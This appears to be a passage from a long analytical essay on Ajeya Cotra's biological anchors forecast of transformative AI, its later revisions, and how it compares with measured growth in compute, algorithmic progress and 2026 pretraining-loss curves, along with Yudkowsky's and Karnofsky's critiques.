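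To see whether this was realistic, she estimated the cost of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Her formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. (The report prints 10^11 as the number of parameters here, but only 3 × 10^9 leads to its answer.) Cotra argued that it was no surprise nobody had built one at that price, and that the weak results of meta-learning up to 2020 might only mean the models were too small and the horizons too short.

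She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a step that looks promising long before its consequences are known, as adults praise a child for doing homework. A developer can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero learned in roughly this way. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. A game of Dota 2 lasts about twenty minutes, but OpenAI Five beat people with a horizon of about two. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre long-term strategy.

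Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same share of what remains goes to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. Cotra had no good way to tell which share was closer to the truth, and she found that intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over dates among the people she spoke to.

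### The genome and the whole of evolution

The genome anchor keeps the brain's running speed and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but reduces the parameter count to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution selected among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and perhaps researchers could search for something equally compact. A model with fewer parameters needs fewer examples, so the median estimate falls to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, compared with 10^38 for the long-horizon network.

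Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a system, in which each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per subjective second instead of about a hundred. She found it more plausible to treat the genome as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training must have a long horizon. But even this version has a problem with video games. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so if genome size determined the cost of learning to learn, the video-game model would have cost a little over $2 million in 2020. Many companies could have paid that, but none had produced one.

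The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra puts the start at about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she reasons, the typical ancestor was tiny, so she uses nematodes, a group of small worms, as the standard. With 10^21 animals alive at any moment, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s, the total is 10^25 FLOP/s:

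10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

A later retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45 for this anchor, which is 10,000 times too high.

Cotra expected researchers to search more efficiently than evolution did. Natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival was a noisy test of intelligence because it depended partly on luck. She still left the evolution anchor's median at 10^41, partly for simplicity and partly because she might have missed some of the computation, such as any that took place before true neurons evolved. By contrast, she raised the lifetime anchor a thousandfold to allow for inefficient machines. Both decisions make the forecast later, but neither anchor has enough weight to move the median date very far.

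### Six anchors, six weights

| Anchor | What biology contributes | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to 32 | 10^28 (10^27 before the market adjustment) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's speed | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's speed | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
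| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's speed, generation times | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all ancestral nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgment, starting with the anchor that required the most computation. She gave about a 90% chance that the amount of computation evolution used, or less, would be enough. AlphaStar's training took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons, so machine learning seemed to need less computation than evolution to produce similar abilities. She gave an 80% chance that the computation needed to train the long-horizon network, or less, would be enough. She regarded that anchor as a naive, somewhat cautious default because it assumes no shortcuts in teaching long-term skills.

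The remaining weights depend on how much Cotra expected shortcuts to reduce the horizon. She thought they could plausibly bring it down from months to hours or days, so she gave the medium horizon the most weight, but she was less confident that they could reduce it to seconds. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because of the market argument and partly because machines consistently need many more examples than people to learn a comparable skill. The sample-efficiency gap therefore counts against early dates twice, once in the thousandfold penalty and again in the weight. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the penalty is part of the most plausible version of the anchor, and the weight reflects how plausible even that version is.

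The overall median is close to the median for the medium-horizon network. Astral Codex Ten notes that the extreme anchors largely cancel out, so using only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast. The other anchors mainly determine how much probability goes to very early and very late dates.

### From FLOP to a year

Cotra spent much less time on the forecasts that turn the requirement into a date, and least of all on algorithmic progress. Her main evidence on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained leading image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019. By 2019, matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, took 44 times less training compute, a halving every 16 months. Christiano thought an older survey of six fields of computing was consistent with halving times between 13 and 36 months.

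She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten puts this at about 30% a year, or a halving roughly every two and a half years. She argued that researchers can tune their methods directly on a well-defined benchmark, but that nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. Such a task might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that she had done very little research on this input and that many readers would want to change it.

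Cotra assumes that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP of computing in 2020 and that this amount doubles about every two and a half years. She also assumes that the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that spending then doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon network shows how hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress combine. In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26. By 2045 a dollar buys 10^20 FLOP and spending has reached its limit of a little over $400 billion, so the largest affordable run is about 4 × 10^31 FLOP. Better algorithms have halved the computation required ten times since 2020, so matching that run with 2020 methods would take about a thousand times as much computation, or 4 × 10^34 FLOP. This is just above the anchor's median requirement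 of 3 × 10^34. Cotra's curves flatten as they approach their limits, which helps explain why her median date is a few years later.

On these assumptions, the affordable amount of computation, measured as its equivalent using 2020 methods, grows tenfold about every two and a half years while spending is rising quickly, and about every four years once spending reaches its limit. If an anchor is too low by a factor of ten, correcting it therefore moves its date only two and a half to four years later. An error in one of the growth rates is more serious because its effect builds up every year.

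Cotra's best guess for the median was about 2050 (Astral Codex Ten gives 2053). *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares this forecast with the conservative and aggressive versions she also published. The best guess gives an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100. The conservative version has a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036, while the aggressive one has a median of 2040 and a 45% chance by 2036. All three use the same model with different inputs that Cotra considered defensible. She assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if even the computation of evolution would not be enough.

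### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave a 15% chance of it arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. These were her personal probabilities, informed by the model but not calculated from a new version of it.

The most important change was to the kind of AI she was forecasting. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought an AI that could do most of the work of AI research would be enough. Suppose the field needs ten more years to build an AI scientist. If it first builds AI systems that make its own research ten times as fast, those ten years shrink to one. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

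This lower target weakened the case for long horizons. AI research consists largely of programming, for which developers have huge amounts of training data and quick feedback. A model could speed up this research a great deal by doing work similar to what it had seen in training, even if it learned unfamiliar skills less efficiently than a person. Cotra had seen little evidence since 2020 that machines were approaching human sample efficiency or that meta-learning required less compute than she had thought. But she now expected the first transformative systems to do without human sample efficiency and to help develop later systems that had it. She also gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model about the size of the brain with a horizon of one subjective second.

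Other changes pointed in the same direction. Scaling up had continued to work, though it might have stalled, and on some benchmarks AI had improved faster than forecasters expected. Cotra had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, a gap equal to about eight years of her projected price decline.

In 2022, DeepMind researchers published scaling laws, known as Chinchilla after their model, that pointed towards later dates. They showed that training data should grow in proportion to parameters, not to their 0.8th power, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as much data rather than 6.3 times. This delays the forecast because Cotra sets the model's size by comparison with the brain and then asks how much data a model of that size needs. Some readers found the delay odd, since the discovery made training cheaper. A forecaster who fixed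 the level of performance instead would conclude that a smaller model trained on more data could reach it at lower cost, and would bring the date forward. The same experiment can therefore move the forecast in either direction, depending on what the forecaster fixes, which is a good reason to be wary of treating the brain's size as a fixed requirement.

Cotra acknowledged that she might be changing her mind too slowly, since a large revision would make her earlier report look worse. She also saw pressure toward shorter timelines, because most of her friends already expected transformative AI soon and she spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow progress.

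Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published an extended version of the model in 2023. In Cotra's original, hardware and algorithms improve at rates she sets in advance, so AI has no effect on the pace of research until someone trains a transformative model. Davidson made those rates depend on how much work goes into research, and allowed AI to do a growing share of that work. AI systems that aren't yet transformative can then help improve chips and algorithms, which leads to more capable systems that can do still more of the research. Profits from AI can also attract more investment. Progress is therefore fastest just before the transformative threshold, and an anchor that is ten times too low makes the forecast date too early by less than it would in Cotra's version.

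According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had already drawn on Davidson's research for her 2022 update, which listed the same feedback as one reason to expect earlier dates. The two revisions, each of about ten years, therefore overlap, and adding them together would count the feedback twice.

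## How did the biological anchors forecast fare against the growth of AI since 2020?

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published a retrospective on Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had checked Davidson's version of the model against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and AI companies' plans for the following years. The most important comparison concerns effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base year. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

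| Input | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (spending, price and length of runs together) | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 in the table is the expected 3.6 divided by the expected 1.3. The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, but it is a useful measure of the error, because training compute alone grew as fast as the forecasters had expected training compute and algorithms to grow together.

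Alexander finds that both forecasters were close to the truth on spending and the price of computing, and he credits them with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. Cotra's figures for 2025 support his view. She forecast that the year's most expensive training run would cost $1 billion, which would have bought 4 × 10^26 FLOP at her assumed price, about what Epoch AI estimates for the largest runs. The match was partly luck, because Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. If her price was still too high in 2025, the largest runs cost well under $1 billion, and her overestimates of price and spending cancelled out.

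Neither forecaster allowed for longer training runs. A developer can get more computation out of the same chips by training one model on them for more weeks, and this probably explains much of the difference between 2.8 and 3.6. Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate for long. If a run that takes three months today became 1.3 times longer every year, it would take more than three years a decade from now.

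Cotra's forecast also changes pace, which the single rate of 3.6 doesn't show. To get from GPT-3 to her figure for 2025, training compute has to grow by a factor of about 4.2 a year. After 2025 she expected spending to double only every two years, which slows the growth of effective compute to a factor of about 2.5 a year. Her forecast of physical computation was therefore very accurate for the years we can check, and the large error up to 2025 was in algorithmic progress.

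### Six years of compound growth

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Six years of growth from there gives:

3 × 10^23 × 3.6^6 ≈ 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the expected rate

3 × 10^23 × 10.7^6 ≈ 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP at the measured rate

The second result is about 700 times the first. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of about 150, and faster growth in training compute for the remaining factor of four or five. Both results are in the unit Cotra used for her anchors, the computation a developer with 2020 methods would need, so extrapolating them gives the year when each anchor comes within reach.

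| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Reached at 3.6 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, with Cotra's adjustments | 10^28 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2027 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |

The medium-horizon network matters most, because its median is close to the median of Cotra's whole distribution. Even at the expected rate, this simple extrapolation gives an earlier date than her 2050, because it leaves out the slowdown in spending. Crox did the calculation properly, by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, and got 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Alexander remarks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to this date. The simple extrapolation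 supports this, since it puts the medium-horizon network within reach in about 2032 if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and training compute grows by the expected factor of 2.8.

Alexander also points out that 2030 fits forecasters' current views. This is weak support for the model, because those forecasters have seen the same growth that Crox put into it. The corrected version also keeps the original estimate of how much computation is enough, which nobody has been able to test yet. If effective compute passes 10^31 and then 3 × 10^34 without transformative AI, that estimate was too low, even if the growth rates are accurate.

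### Why Cotra's figure for algorithms was too low

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found a 44-fold saving in training compute over seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Hernandez and Brown also cited a standard set of mathematical optimisation problems, on which software improvements alone halved the solving time about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, or a factor of about 1.9 a year. Cotra used a lower factor of 1.3 a year to allow for the narrowness of these tasks.

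Cotra's caution and her choice of evidence each added about four years to the forecast. In the simple extrapolation, the medium-horizon network comes within reach in about 2040 if algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, as she assumed, in 2036 at the 1.7 her evidence supported, and in 2032 at the measured rate of 3.

Cotra's reasoning about narrow tasks was sensible, but a task's difficulty turned out to matter more than its narrowness. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task and a hard one. Hernandez and Brown's classifiers had to match AlexNet's accuracy, which had become an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to reach it with less compute. Much more room for improvement remained on the hardest tasks that AI can do.

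Scale is another part of the explanation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of a network run for each token. In Davidson's invented figures, this design makes a training run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A test that stops at AlexNet's accuracy uses only small training runs, so it would miss most of a gain like this.

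An experiment on small models fits this explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency at that scale rose about 44-fold over the six years, mostly because of better data. That is 1.9 times a year, close to Hernandez and Brown's result and far below 3 times a year. Scale may not be the whole reason, though, since AI companies also have methods they don't publish.

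Cotra multiplied growth in spending by growth in algorithmic efficiency, but these inputs are not independent if many efficiency gains depend on scale. Part of the measured threefold improvement may exist only because training runs kept getting bigger. Algorithmic progress would then slow when growth in spending slowed, and a date of 2030 calculated from the rates of 2020 to 2025 would be too early.

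Davidson expects this effect to be small if a company compares its algorithms often. Suppose it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and the old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The new algorithms then look about 3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use them to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. These numbers are invented too, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real ones.

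### Two early warnings

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Cotra's model added little to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The argument was that if computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, it will eventually meet any requirement, even the amount of computation performed by the whole of evolution. Alexander never fully accepted this objection. He replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's calculation still adds something by working out when computing would meet the requirement.

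Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent less time on it than on any other part. He praised her for saying so but complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". The measurements support his complaint. Cotra carefully divided her probability among six anchors, but a tenfold error in an anchor moves its date by only a few years, while changing algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3 moves the medium-horizon date by about eight years.

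Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident, because it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and for how fast computing gets cheaper, though both were uncertain and could change over time. A range from 1.3 to 3 for algorithmic progress would have spread the medium-horizon date over most of the 2030s, even without the uncertainty in the anchor itself. Alexander notes that Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Even her aggressive version had a median of 2040, ten years after Crox's recalculated date.

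### Where real models fall on the scale

GPT-3's training used about a third of 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's figure for the computation in one human lifetime. At the measured growth rate of 3.6 times a year, the largest training runs would have passed that figure in about 2021. The largest runs of 2025 used 400 to 500 times the lifetime figure but did not produce a system that could replace people at most work.

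Cotra expected 10^24 FLOP to be too little, so she raised the lifetime anchor to 10^28 with a thousandfold penalty for machines' inefficient learning and a market adjustment. But if algorithms improved threefold every year, the largest training runs of 2025 were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times this adjusted median. AI has not yet caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low even after these adjustments. This supports her decision to give it only 5% of the weight.

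The best information for 2026 comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some took much less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning.

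"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks Anthropic's biggest models could have larger totals without contradicting the statement, and supposes that Claude Fable 5 was trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That would still be less than the largest runs of 2025. If the record had kept growing 3.6 times a year, it would have reached about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. Another developer may have trained a model that large, but companies usually keep these totals secret.

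McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his colleague Jared Kaplan goes further and says that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run. Kaplan still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. His view fits poorly with Cotra's model, which estimates when a company can afford one sufficiently large run. If Kaplan is right, the computation that limits progress is increasingly used to work out how to train a model, and the final run's FLOP count doesn't include it.

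Models with these modest totals can do a great deal. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models' task time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. When Alexander wrote in February 2026, time horizons had risen from seconds to nearly a day. Later that year, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

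METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take a person, while Cotra's effective horizon length concerns how soon a model gets feedback in training. A model can learn from feedback on every token and then work for hours. Alexander conflates the two measures when he concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds. The anchor is a claim that about 10^31 FLOP of training with such quick feedback would be enough, and even at the measured rate of growth, developers will not reach that amount until about 2027.

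### Did progress speed up in 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of evidence about AI's growth, based on pretraining loss. This measure, also called log-perplexity, shows how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. It falls as effective compute rises, so outsiders can use it to follow progress even when a company keeps its training compute secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a huge body of data. He also proposes that developers use loss to agree on shared safety limits.

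Cotra, who now works at METR, compared 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5 with Denain and Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR later estimated 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the new pace lasts, effective compute will grow faster than the 10.7 times a year in Crox's calculation, and a forecast of 2030 may be too late.

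In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have combined all of that research and used computing power that it had been unable to exploit before. It had time to do this, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it definitely happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

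The earlier part of OpenAI's curve supports gw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Any improvement would look steep after that stall. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The average fall was nearly 0.06 a year, which is faster than the old trend but only a little over a third of the new rate.

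The shape of the curve might also be partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss if nobody corrects for it.

Anthropic's loss curve offers a way to check whether the whole industry sped up. Kaplan (2026) published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to Pachocki. In the figures 机器之心 reports from it, loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237.

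Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026. Its best unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, a fall of about 0.043 a year since Mythos Preview, which is twice the earlier rate. But this compares a released model with an unreleased one, and Anthropic may have had better unreleased models in April. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but a less clear one than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A general speed-up should have appeared at both companies. It was weak at Anthropic, so most of OpenAI's sudden improvement is better explained by OpenAI catching up.

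A steady fall in loss is still impressive, because each further reduction takes a larger increase in effective compute than the last. Kaplan stresses that loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3, at 0.876, but scores only 137. Models with nearly the same pretraining loss can therefore differ greatly in ability, which limits how well the loss curve can predict when AI will reach human level.

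The capability indexes show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a 5 December research note, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, and that improving this skill can raise test scores even when loss barely changes.

Progress on the indexes did speed up earlier, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around that time in three of four measures. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. In a comment added later to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025.

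Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write the company's code. That would be the feedback Davidson added to Cotra's model, and it could speed up progress further. Nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Such a gain would raise the rate of progress once and then leave it steady. A second doubling at either company would be much harder to explain without the feedback.

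## Can the brain tell us how much computation a different kind of machine needs?

Crox corrected the growth of effective compute but kept Cotra's estimate of how much compute is enough. That estimate comes from biology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks biology can't supply one. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and an anonymous internet user.

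### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky treats the date of AGI as depending on three factors: the supply of computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge. Anyone can plot the first, the second is much harder to plot, and he thinks we know almost nothing about the third. As knowledge accumulates, the requirement falls while the supply rises, so some day the supply will be enough, but forecasters can plot only the supply. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, but evolution used methods unlike any engineer's.

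Yudkowsky compares forecasting AGI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's power use. Nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because we know that neurons and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because we know less about it.

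Holden Karnofsky responded to Yudkowsky's comparison with watts in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as machines used more power, if machines were just coming within range of the brain's consumption, and if no better measure existed. He thinks computation meets these conditions. His argument therefore depends partly on an observed link between computation and ability in machines, which Yudkowsky's comparison leaves out.

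Yudkowsky also denies that the brain sets a minimum on the computation a machine needs. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that any quick act of perception takes no more than 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by running vast numbers of neurons in parallel. A fast chip can do parallel work one step after another, but many slow processors can't always replace a fast one, because some steps depend on the results of others. A good enough program might therefore need fewer operations than a brain.

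Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec, who he says forecast strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain's computing power. In 1988 programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, without first spending thousands or billions of times as much computation on training. Moravec had no way of knowing that AI would move to a method that required so much training. Even in 2007, the winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to turn a lot more computation into one better model. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity.

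There is less evidence of failure than this suggests. In his 1998 article, Moravec allowed until about 2048 for the hardest human skills, and that date hasn't passed. Karnofsky finds even a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive compared with the common view that such AI was nowhere close.

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050 fits the rule exactly. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply tested the rule on past forecasts and found a poor fit, which improved only after arbitrarily dropping all dates beyond 2100. The corrected model is a better test, because in 2025 Crox used it to get a date of 2030, only five years away, so the method doesn't give thirty years regardless of its inputs.

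Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's treatment of algorithms was stronger. She assumed that the computing power needed for a given result halves every two to three years. If that had always been true, someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. That seems unlikely, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks more than a few layers deep. If algorithms had instead improved threefold each year, the rate measured since 2020, the 2006 methods would have needed about 60,000 times as much computing power. That is easier to believe, although the old methods might have failed at any scale.

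### Karnofsky's limits

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes a good deal of this. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error, and expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader. He also thinks computing power is probably not the only obstacle. He uses the model to set limits on reasonable opinion:

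| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

He reasons that by 2060, developers will be able to afford almost any training run they could plausibly need and will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if they still hadn't succeeded.

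If some amount of computation is certainly enough, a forecaster can estimate when a lack of computation will no longer be the obstacle. But less might also be enough, so this reasoning can't rule out an early date. Karnofsky capped the probability for 2036 at 50% for other reasons, mainly that too many uncertain developments would have to happen within 15 years. That cap has held up worst, because the corrected model now has a median of 2030.

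In passages that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra herself reasons that her model's probabilities ought to be too low, because it follows one route to transformative AI and somebody may find a cheaper one. She still treats them as a rough central estimate, because a lack of data, testing or regulation could cause delays. She expected the model to be too optimistic about years like 2025 and too pessimistic about years like 2075.

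Yudkowsky replied that an amount of computation is an upper bound only if the method works at that scale. He suspected the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender. Nobody has run the exact experiment, because developers changed the design as they scaled it up. OpenAI's pretraining loss stalled after GPT-4 but later began to fall again. These networks still learn by predicting text, so the evidence favours Karnofsky.

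By Yudkowsky's standard, the lifetime anchor is neither an upper nor a lower bound. People become skilled adults on about 10^24 FLOP, but they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. A machine without that head start may need far more, as the largest runs of 2025 suggest, while a better design might need less. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes the lifetime and evolution anchors as differing on whether most of the work of intelligence happens while the individual learns or happened earlier, in producing the brain's initial structure and its way of learning. The neural network anchors are bounds only if training still works at their scale and feedback at the assumed intervals is enough.

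The evolution anchor is the best justified, because evolution did produce human intelligence. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply objected that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that the computation one needs is a poor guide to what the other needs. Karnofsky answered that one process can be a reasonable ceiling for another even if the two are very different. He thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. His argument seems right, provided that the figure for evolution includes everything a rerun would need.

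### Worms and their surroundings

The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is based on nematode worms because they are so numerous. By Cotra's estimates, a human brain computes 100 billion times as much as a worm's nervous system, but there are more than 100 billion worms for every person. Today's seven billion people therefore perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25. For most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none, while tiny animals were probably about as numerous as they are now.

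One critic on LessWrong argues that counting the worms' computation discredits the whole project, since what happened inside individual worms obviously has no bearing on how humans evolved. This is a fair objection to a central estimate, because most of those worms were never our ancestors, but including irrelevant computation in an upper bound only makes the bound looser. Cotra used the figure both as a probable upper bound and as the median of one of her anchors.

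Leaving out some of the necessary computation would undermine an upper bound more than counting too much. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, points out that animals evolve in an environment, so anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate that environment as well as the animals' neurons. AlphaGo's developers likewise had to compute the state of the Go board as well as the network's moves. Cotra did expect an environment to need much less computation than the AI acting in it, but she wrote this about training a model on long tasks.

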